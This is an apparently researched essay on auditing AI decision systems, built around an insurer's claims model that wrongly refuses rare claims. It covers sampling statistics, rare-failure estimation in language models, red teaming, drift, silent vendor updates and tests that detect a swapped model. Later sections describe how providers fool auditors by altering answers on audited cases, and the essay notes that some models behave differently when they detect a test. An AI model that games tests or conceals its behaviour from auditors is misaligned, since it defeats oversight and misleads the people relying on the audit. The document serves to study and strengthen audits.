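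Sampling works much better for testing whether the system decides at most one claim in 1,000 wrongly. An auditor can establish that with 95% confidence from 2,995 clean files. But a sample of that size has about a 45% chance of including at least one of the 200 refusals, and a single error would prevent the auditor from confirming that the system meets this standard, even though it does. A plan that allows for one error needs about 4,740 files.

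A wrongful refusal that turns up in the sample may look like a stray mistake. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number. For a learned model, examining the nature and cause is probably more valuable than counting, since even one bad refusal gives engineers a file to experiment on. An auditor who records only "1 in 10,000, within tolerance" loses that chance to investigate.

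### Files drawn in clusters

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even though the 200 refusals have a common cause, because only the draws have to be independent. They are independent if the auditor draws each file at random from the whole list.

A sample can be less informative when the auditor draws files in groups. Suppose the insurer keeps its files by repair shop and, to save time, the auditor picks 20 shops at random and reads 30 files from each. One shop uses an odd invoice layout that the model misreads. If that shop is in the sample, the auditor learns little from its other 29 files after reading the first. If it isn't, the auditor never sees the problem.

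Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If single files vary with variance σ², and any two files from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the sum over a cluster of m files has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the files were independent, the variance would be mσ², so the factor in brackets is how much clustering multiplies it. The factor is 1 when ρ is 0, because files from one shop are then no more alike than any others. When ρ is 1, a shop's files are either all right or all wrong, so each shop counts as one file. With clusters of 30 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, and 600 files carry about as much information as 600/15.5, or 39, independent ones. If all 600 are correct, the auditor's upper limit on the error rate is roughly 7.4% instead of 0.5%.

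A correlation of 0.5 is high, but even a modest one weakens the evidence. With ρ = 0.05, the 600 files provide about as much evidence as 245 independent ones. The auditor seldom knows ρ in advance and can't estimate it from a clean sample, because the sample contains no errors that could show clustering.

The AICPA treats a sample of all vouchers from three business days as three sampling units, however many vouchers there are, and considers so few blocks generally inadequate. It also warns against sampling at regular intervals from a list that has a pattern. If a construction firm's payroll lists crews of ten, each with a leader and nine workers, an auditor who takes every tenth name gets either all the crew leaders or none of them. Claim numbers can contain patterns too, for instance if the last digit depends on how the claim arrived.

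### Comparing two groups

A regulator may want to know whether the system approves claims from two groups of people at different rates. This takes far more data than a limit on the overall error rate, because both approval rates are uncertain and the auditor has to estimate the difference between them. With n people from each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

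where p₁ and p₂ are now the approval rates. If both are near 50%, a margin of two percentage points takes about 4,800 people per group. If both are near 90%, as at the insurer, about 1,730 are enough. Halving the margin always quadruples the number.

The sample must also include enough people from each group. If one group makes up 5% of claimants, a random draw from all claims would need about 96,000 files to include 4,800 from that group, so sampling each group separately is better. An insurer that records group membership can skip sampling and count all its approvals by group. If it doesn't record a trait such as ethnicity, someone has to find it out or guess it, and wrong guesses usually make a real gap look smaller.

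A gap in approval rates still doesn't show that the system made more mistakes about one group, since the groups may have filed different claims. To compare error rates, the auditor needs a reference answer for every sampled claim, and the sample must be large because mistakes are rare. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 0.02% of one group's claims and 0.04% of the other's. Measuring that gap to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 58,000 files per group. With a sample of ordinary size, an auditor could miss a doubling of the error rate.

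Making many comparisons creates the opposite danger. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and no real gap exists in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers who certify aircraft software have met an extreme version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years.

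The two NASA researchers also examined ways to avoid the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment, they calculated that one program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years. Another is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by vote. That works if the programs fail independently, but confirming independence at such low failure rates would also take an impractical amount of testing.

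Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. An observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more. By the same reasoning, an auditor who knows nothing else about the insurer and finds 60 clean files should give only about even odds that the next 60 will all be clean.

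Strong prior evidence can raise those odds, but then most of the support for the claim comes from that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants to claim even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-error formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

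In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly and asked why anyone would assume a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND calculation concerns whether to allow mass operation at all. A regulator can see in hindsight that most types of airliner have been safe, but has to decide in advance whether a new type will be safe.

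Events since 2016 show that both of them have a point. By June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND distance. Its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. This is very strong evidence that its cars have fewer such crashes, but Waymo could gather most of it only after it had started carrying passengers. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker, because human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over that distance at the rate in the RAND report.

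The infeasibility argument is correct, but it applies to failures that are both very rare and intolerable. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough to demonstrate injury and crash rates that match those of human drivers. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest", but a decision often requires no more than that. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure reliability where they can, because those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. An insurer can repay a wrongly refused claim of 2,000 with interest, so a proven limit of one error in 1,000 might be adequate for most of its business. Proving that limit takes about 1,500 hours at half an hour per file, and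 proving a limit of one in 10,000 takes ten times as long.

Butler and Finelli also allowed for an exception that seems to fit the insurer. Engineers may be able to measure even extreme reliability if a system receives few inputs in service but can be tested quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only 16 days of testing. The insurer could run a million old claims through its model in less time than it took to receive them. But Butler and Finelli also noted that somebody has to determine whether each output is correct, and for the insurer that means a handler reading the file.

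### When the checker is wrong

Every figure so far assumes that the handler always knows the right answer. Let s be the share of wrong decisions that the handler catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the handler mistakes for wrong ones. The auditor then observes an error rate of

p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the handler catches 90% of wrong decisions and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct ones, which would be respectable on difficult files. On average, 10,000 of the insurer's files contain two wrongful refusals. The handler finds 1.8 of them and raises about 100 false alarms, so the observed error rate is around fifty times the true one. A second handler can remove most of the false alarms by rereading the hundred or so flagged files. Subtracting an assumed false-alarm rate is much less reliable, because the auditor would have to know that rate to within about a hundredth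 of a percentage point.

The limit on the error rate is higher when the handler misses some errors. If there are no false alarms, the zero-error formula gives a limit on p × s, where p is the error rate and s is the share of errors the handler notices. If the handler notices only half of them, 60 clean files support a limit of 9.7% on the error rate rather than 4.9%.

A very large clean sample should raise some suspicion. A handler who wrongly flagged one correct decision in 1,000 would flag about 30 in 29,956 files. If the handler flagged none, the auditor should ask whether they really worked without seeing the system's decisions.

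People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study in which researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles would normally have been reported to the police. Human drivers' crashes, by contrast, are undercounted, since about 32% of injury crashes never enter police records, according to an official estimate that Waymo cites. Waymo corrects for this when it compares injuries of any severity but has no correction for serious ones, so its cars' advantage there probably looks smaller than it is.

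The audit also needs a rule for files that the handler can't judge. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who can't test an item should ordinarily count it as a deviation. Replacing files that have missing or confusing paperwork with easier ones could remove the files that matter, because the insurer's rare claims have unusual paperwork.

The handler's misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. The same probably holds for a model and the person who checks it. A handler who learned the job from the same past claims has hardly ever seen the rare kind and may refuse it for what look like good reasons. If the handler gets all 200 wrong, the auditor could have the handler read all million files and still find no wrongful refusals.

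## Can better-chosen tests reveal failures that random samples miss?

An auditor can choose which files to test instead of drawing them at random, by focusing on claims that look riskier and using each answer to help decide where to look next. But every way of choosing tests relies on something the auditor knows or assumes about the errors, and the result can be worthless if that assumption is wrong.

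### Sampling where trouble is likely

Suppose a claims handler says the insurer's system seems to struggle with unusual paperwork. The auditor sets apart 2,000 claims with such paperwork, and they happen to include all 200 wrongful refusals. One in ten claims in this group was wrongly refused, so a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrongful refusal. A random sample of 60 from the whole archive had a 1.2% chance.

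This is stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the claims into groups (strata), samples each separately and weights the results by stratum size. If 3 of the 30 files are wrong, the stratum adds 10% × 0.2% = 0.02% to the estimated overall deviation rate. The auditor still knows little about the other 998,000 claims, since 30 clean files from them leave an upper limit of 9.5% on their error rate.

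Without the handler's remark, the auditor might have stratified by region or by the age of the policy. If the fault is unrelated to either, 60 files spread across the strata in proportion to size have the same 1.2% chance of revealing it as before. Stratifying helps to find a fault only if the strata roughly separate the affected files from the rest.

Importance sampling is more flexible. Any claim can enter the sample, but suspicious ones are more likely to, and the auditor corrects for this afterwards. Suppose each of the 2,000 odd claims gets 100 times the chance of an ordinary one. Sixty draws then have a 64% chance of including at least one of the 200 refusals. To keep the oversampling from inflating the estimate, the auditor gives each wrong file the weight

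weight = chance under plain random drawing / chance under the actual drawing

For an odd claim this is about 0.012. On average the 60 draws include one wrongful refusal, so the average estimate of the error rate is 0.012/60, or 0.02%, which is the true rate.

If the suspicion is misplaced and the 200 refusals are among the ordinary claims, the chance of finding one drops to 1.0%, slightly lower than with blind drawing. If a wrong file did turn up, it would have a weight of about 1.2, so the estimate would jump from zero to 2%, a hundred times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. An auditor can find more failures than before and still get a useless estimate, because the estimate depends on a few very large weights.

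### Making a rare output common

Researchers have recently applied importance sampling to language models, whose answers to the same request vary and may be harmful only once in 10,000 tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

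To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, the researchers drew them from an unsafe version of the model. They located a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing and partly removed it, so that harmful answers became common. From k answers x₁ to xₖ by the unsafe version, they estimated the original model's probability of answering harmfully as

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

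Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version give that exact answer, and h is 1 if a language-model judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give counts for one hundredth. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

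The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) created an unsafe version by comparing a model before and after safety training, then reversing the training's effect on the output probabilities, and going beyond it, until failures were frequent. Reweighting worked best on short code expressions, whose failures all took one form. On longer functions, failures took several forms that the unsafe version didn't always reproduce, and reweighting sometimes missed by a wide margin. Extrapolating the trend in the failure rate back to the original model avoided these large errors, but it relies on the trend staying regular. With about 1,000 labelled outputs per estimate, 37 of the 41 ALE estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

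Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a second one. They periodically shift effort to unfinished answers that seem likely to fail, judging by the model's internal signals.

An outside auditor often has no access to such internals. A more basic problem for the insurer is that these methods estimate how often a given input leads to a bad output, whereas a conventional scoring model gives the same claim the same score every time. The difficulty is finding a claim that triggers a failure. Auditors can also use importance sampling over inputs, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that it often finds no triggering input for the rarest failures and then estimates their probability as zero.

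### Choosing each query from earlier answers

In active auditing, the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next query. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for checking whether a model works equally well for two groups. BAFA estimates the gap between the two groups' AUCs. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive example, such as a toxic comment, above a random negative one.

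BAFA uses surrogates, which are small language models (versions of BERT) that stand in for the audited model. After each batch of queries, it fits two surrogates that approximately reproduce every answer so far. It fits one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible, so the true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA then queries the texts on which the surrogates disagree most, because those answers will narrow the range most.

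Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two tasks. In the first, they audited a toxicity classifier they had deliberately biased by corrupting its training labels. BAFA needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and BAFA measured the gap between men and women with 340 queries instead of 1,748. The researchers summarize the reduction as one order of magnitude, but it was smaller when less precision was needed. To get within 0.05 on the biographies, BAFA needed 148 queries and stratified sampling needed 212.

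BAFA's range is trustworthy only if a surrogate can imitate the audited model. The toxicity classifier was itself related to BERT, and the range contained the true gap at least 95% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, it did so only 33% to 37% of the time. The misses were small, about 0.01 on average, but an auditor who presented the range as a guarantee would usually have been wrong. Hartmann and colleagues advise against presenting it as one when the surrogate and the audited model differ in architecture. They also caution that a run takes hours on a graphics processor and that the result covers one measure on one dataset at one moment.

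BAFA reduces the number of queries an auditor needs, but queries may not be what the auditor is short of. It requires the correct answer and the group membership for every text in the pool, which has about 50,000 texts in each task. If the texts were insurance claims that each took half an hour to label, handlers would need 25,000 hours to prepare the pool.

A method that measures an average gap can also miss the insurer's 200 refusals. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, point out that disparities among very rare inputs barely affect the overall figure. Their active auditor, ALeBi, tests only how a model treats members of different groups relative to one another, which reveals less of the model to the auditor. With extra queries, a version of ALeBi can still work when the owner falsifies some answers to hide bias, provided that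 most answers are true and similar inputs normally get the same result. Learned models don't always treat similar inputs alike, however. If a model is very flexible and its owner can alter it after the audit, no choice of queries beats random sampling.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Auditors can also save work by not fixing the sample size in advance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested whether a model's rates of favourable decisions for men and women differed by more than five percentage points. After each query they computed

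Λ = log(best fit with a gap above 5 points / best fit with a gap of at most 5 points)

where "fit" is the probability of the observed decisions. The audit reports a violation once Λ reaches 2.77, when a gap above the limit fits the data 16 times as well. It reports compliance if Λ falls to −1.56, and otherwise continues for up to 4,000 queries.

For a model with a 17-point gap, the audit reached the right verdict in all 20 runs, after an average of 191 queries. For a model with a 9-point gap, it averaged 2,349 queries, and a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict. When the gap was near the limit, the audit mostly failed to decide. On another measure, which compared only people who deserved the favourable decision, 80% of runs were inconclusive for a model with a 7.5-point gap. A fixed-size test always got that case right, but it was almost certain to, because it used data on all 3,362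 people in the pool from which the researchers had computed the correct answer.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error rates for their stopping rule. An auditor who runs an ordinary significance test after every file, and stops at the first significant result, will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong. Statisticians avoid this with e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings from betting against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however they bet and whenever they stop.

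*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies this to audits in which the auditor follows hunches. Suppose the insurer asserts that its system is right at least 95% of the time in every group of claims above some minimum size. The auditor bets that it is right only 75% of the time on claims with unusual paperwork. Each wrong decision in that group multiplies the stake by 0.25/0.05 = 5, and each right one by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. If the first two decisions checked were wrong, the stake would rise to 25 and the insurer's assertion would be refuted. In the researchers' experiments, 20 observations were sometimes enough.

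The minimum group size determines what such an audit can find. If it is 1% of claims, every group has at least 10,000 members, and the 200 refusals make up at most 2% of any group. The insurer's claim is then true, and its system should pass. To catch the fault, the auditor would have to lower the minimum and also think of a group in which the refusals are concentrated. The auditor also can't use the files to estimate the average error rate, having deliberately looked for difficult ones.

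### Forecasting from a small test

A company may test a model on 1,000 requests and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures that appear only at the larger scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular bad output. Two requests may both have produced only safe answers so far, even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the bad output and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance.

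The forecast uses the ten highest probabilities in the test. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny values. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores will roughly follow a straight line:

log(share of requests scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest score is roughly the score to expect once per 1,000 requests, and the tenth highest is roughly the score to expect once per 100. Extending this trend gives an estimate of the score to expect once per 100,000.

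Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit.

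One fixed text is a crude proxy, since a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and found that innocent changes of wording could matter enormously. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test requests with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

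1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were close to what the researchers found. However, a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every original request in both parts, so the "unseen" requests were very similar to the test requests. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst test request, because F is 1 beyond that point. The straight-line fit can, but it assumes that the tail stays regular.

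Both forecasts fail if future requests differ from past ones, for instance because attackers adapt. Even if nothing changes, the insurer's errors violate the assumption of a regular tail. A random test of 1,000 claims has an 82% chance of including none of the rare kind. The system handles every other claim correctly, so the test would contain no near misses to extrapolate from, and the forecast would be falsely reassuring.

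### What an attack can prove

Adversarial testers, often called red teams, try to make a system fail. Finding one failure proves that it exists, however many tests they ran, as long as the reference answer is right.

This suits the insurer rather well, because its model can decide artificial claims in seconds. Suppose testers build one claim for every combination of 20 policy types, 50 kinds of damage and 30 sets of paperwork. Among these 30,000 claims, a combination that is very rare in practice appears as often as the most common one. If the system refuses a tenth of them, handlers can read all 3,000 refusals in 1,500 hours, which is less work than reading 10,000 random files that could still miss the fault. The artificial claims are certain to expose the fault if the handlers judge correctly and the testers' lists include every feature that sets the rare kind apart. If the lists leave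 one out, the tests could miss it.

A successful attack does not show how often the failure occurs. The testers might have found a fault that causes 200 refusals a year, or one triggered only by a claim so odd that nobody will ever file it. Jones and colleagues warn that deliberate searches can turn up failures too rare to matter, and can also miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. The insurer would still have to search its archive to count the wrongful refusals.

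An unsuccessful attack also does not show that the system is sound. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit certifies a system only if the auditor's strategy would, with enough attempts, find any failing group above the minimum size. Random sampling combined with a suitable statistical model can meet this condition, but it may require far more attempts than is practical. They recommend combining experts' hunches with systematic search, because experts can find some faults quickly and a systematic search will eventually reach those that no expert thought of.

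## Does an audit finding still hold after the audit?

Suppose an auditor tests the insurer's system in March, finds no errors in 2,995 files, and reports that the system decides at most one claim in 1,000 wrongly. In April a storm changes the mix of claims. In May the vendor updates the model, and in June somebody edits a setting. By July the report may no longer describe the system in use, though nobody has done anything improper. A dishonest company can also show the auditor one model while using another on its customers.

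### When the claims change

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results less applicable. It can happen even if the model stays the same. The auditor's limit of one in 1,000 applies to the mix of claims in March, so it may no longer hold if difficult claims become more common.

Lenders often measure a shift in inputs with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the cases into bins, for example by amount or by how they arrived, and compares each bin's share at the time of the audit, eᵢ, with its share now, aᵢ:

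PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

The index is zero if no share has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and a value above 0.25 needs an investigation. If the share of claims filed by phone rises from 10% to 20%, the index is 0.08.

If the insurer's rare kind of claim becomes ten times as common, the system will wrongly refuse 2,000 claims a year instead of 200. The error rate will then be one in 500, so the auditor's finding will no longer be true. Yet even if an analyst had given this kind of claim its own bin, the index would be only 0.004, because the bin's share would rise only from 0.02% to 0.2%. The index can stay this low despite the added harm because it measures only how much of the business has changed.

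The right answers can also change while the claims look the same. If a court rules that a standard policy covers a kind of water damage that insurers used to exclude, refusing such a claim becomes an error, even though it was correct before the ruling. Statistics about the inputs can't detect this change, so someone has to establish new reference answers for recent claims.

If the insurer retrains the model itself, part of the old finding can carry over. Running both versions on the audited year's claims shows where they disagree, and it also limits the new version's error rate. Any claim that the new version gets wrong is either one that the old version also got wrong or one on which the two differ, so

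new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate

If the audit put the old version's error rate at no more than 0.1%, and the two versions disagree on 0.3% of claims, the new version is wrong on at most 0.4% of them. Handlers can tighten this limit by reading the roughly 3,000 files on which the versions disagree. But the insurer needs both versions to compare them, and a customer of a hosted model often has access only to the current one.

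### Updates that the customer never sees

Under AS 2201, an auditor can rely on an earlier test only if the control has not changed, and the customer of a hosted model may be unable to tell whether the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists many ways a vendor can change a system without announcing it. The vendor can retrain the model or store its parameters with fewer digits to save money. It can also leave the parameters alone and change the system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request), a safety filter, the documents the model draws on, or the rule that routes requests among several models.

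The two researchers examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. Vendors can also change a model without renaming it. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Customers can often avoid such changes by requesting a dated version, but they still have to trust the vendor to supply it. The scores measure disclosure, so they don't show how often vendors change models without announcing it.

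Sometimes the vendor doesn't know about a change either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts for Grok, the chatbot on X, went live because of rogue employees or bad updates. The same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' answers, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. The bugs took weeks to detect, and a duty to disclose changes would not have warned customers during that time.

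### How to detect a replaced model

If the insurer's vendor returns a numerical score, the insurer can keep a few hundred old claims, resubmit them every night and compare the scores to the last decimal place. A retrained model would almost certainly score at least one claim differently. Text is harder to check because a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the customer has to compare distributions of answers.

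Checking whether a vendor is still serving the same model is easiest for a customer who has a trusted copy of it, usually because its developer has published the parameters. *DiFR* (2025) describes two such tests. One measures how much a large set of the vendor's answers differs from a large set of the copy's. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), takes one answer from the vendor for each prompt and ranks it against typically 100 answers from the copy. If the models are the same, the vendor's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. The prompts resemble ordinary requests, because otherwise a vendor who sometimes substitutes a cheaper model could recognise the test and use the genuine one. *API-TAIL* (2026) doesn't need the 100 answers. It calculates how likely the claimed model was to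 give each of the vendor's answers and counts those that are suspiciously improbable.

Chauvin and colleagues need no copy. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and picks one with a probability proportional to

e^(z/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score, so that each has a 50% chance, and a tiny change to the model then raises one of the scores by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance rises to 51%, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds become e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, and its chance exceeds 99%. A customer who used to get both tokens now gets only one.

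To find such ties, the researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those whose answers vary. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each for a baseline, and three times each at every later check. They tested the method on small models they had deliberately altered. Its AUC, here the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, was 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only the answers had an AUC of 0.61 at that price.

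They then monitored 53 commercially hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these in its changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. The causes of the others are less certain, since different hardware or serving software can also break a tie.

Frequent checks, like any repeated significance tests, will eventually raise a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, the betting scores that also let an auditor stop testing at any time. Contracts may be a bigger obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine vendors' terms either prohibited benchmarking or discouraged it through broad restrictions on competitive use.

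An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. The methods can detect even a single step of additional training, which might not alter any decisions. To find out, the insurer would still have to run test claims with known answers.

### Same input, different answer

A customer can set the temperature to zero, which should make a language model always pick the token with the highest score. In practice its answers may still vary, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits,

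(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

An auditor who reruns a claim and gets a different answer can't conclude from this that someone has replaced the model. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the resulting difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Chauvin and colleagues cite 2025 work by He and Thinking Machines Lab that traced variation between runs to this effect and proposed software that removes it. Without such software, a borderline claim could receive a different recommendation depending on how busy the server was.

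Inconsistency can also make a model look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of the 136 question families has an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

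The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. This standard is severe, since a model that gets five of its six answers to a question right has a one in three chance on that question, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure.

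Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that erred at random 2% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 72% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar error rate but did so 92% of the time, because it got the same few questions wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got right only sometimes, and half from questions it never got right, which resemble the insurer's 200 refusals.

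The results on variants should worry auditors more than the results on repeats, because auditors often need to extend a result from one claim to similar ones. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of four questions, the errors were usually confined to one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the other three questions caused few errors.

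These figures are not error rates for ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several older models had failed, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in interpreting images. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

### Showing the auditor a different model

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Some learned models also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody intended them to.

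An online company can do something similar without changing its model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe an example in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), taken from a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a tool that lets outsiders search for advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. As a result, the regulators found fewer scams than they would have with other searches.

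A company can hide a small disparity from an auditor by changing very few answers. Suppose the auditor compares approval rates using 200 cases from each group, and the gap exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point. The company can pass by changing two of its 400 answers.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced a stricter standard for such audits. An estimate is manipulation-proof if it stays accurate when the company later switches to any other model that gives the same answers on the audited cases. An estimate from an ordinary random sample can be accurate when it is made and still fail this standard badly. If the auditor checks half of a group and the model is flexible enough to give any answers on the rest, the company can later move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

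Yan and Zhang showed that an auditor who knows what family of models the company uses can sometimes do better by choosing cases cleverly. If the model is a simple weighted sum, for instance, its answers on well-chosen cases largely determine its answers on others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that this advantage disappears if the model can fit any pattern of answers, because each answer gives no information about the others. After an audit of 10% of each group, the gap in approval rates could fall anywhere in a range 180 percentage points wide, out of a possible 200. Only the number of cases from each group matters, so no strategy beats random sampling. In their experiments on two larger datasets, a company using simple linear models could change the gap only slightly after the audit, while one using flexible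 models based on decision trees could sometimes change it a great deal.

An auditor may also know some of the right answers in advance. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, showed that this doesn't help if the company knows them too, for instance because they come from a public dataset. The company can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Private reference answers are more useful, because a company that alters its model's answers to look fair will tend to make more of those answers wrong. But unaltered models also made mistakes about 10% to 20% of the time in these experiments, and the company could hide its alterations among them, concealing fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. On an easy task, recognising smiles in photographs, checking more cases eventually made concealment impossible. In the other three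 tests, some concealment remained possible even with the largest audits, of 5,000 cases.

### How far the gap can grow

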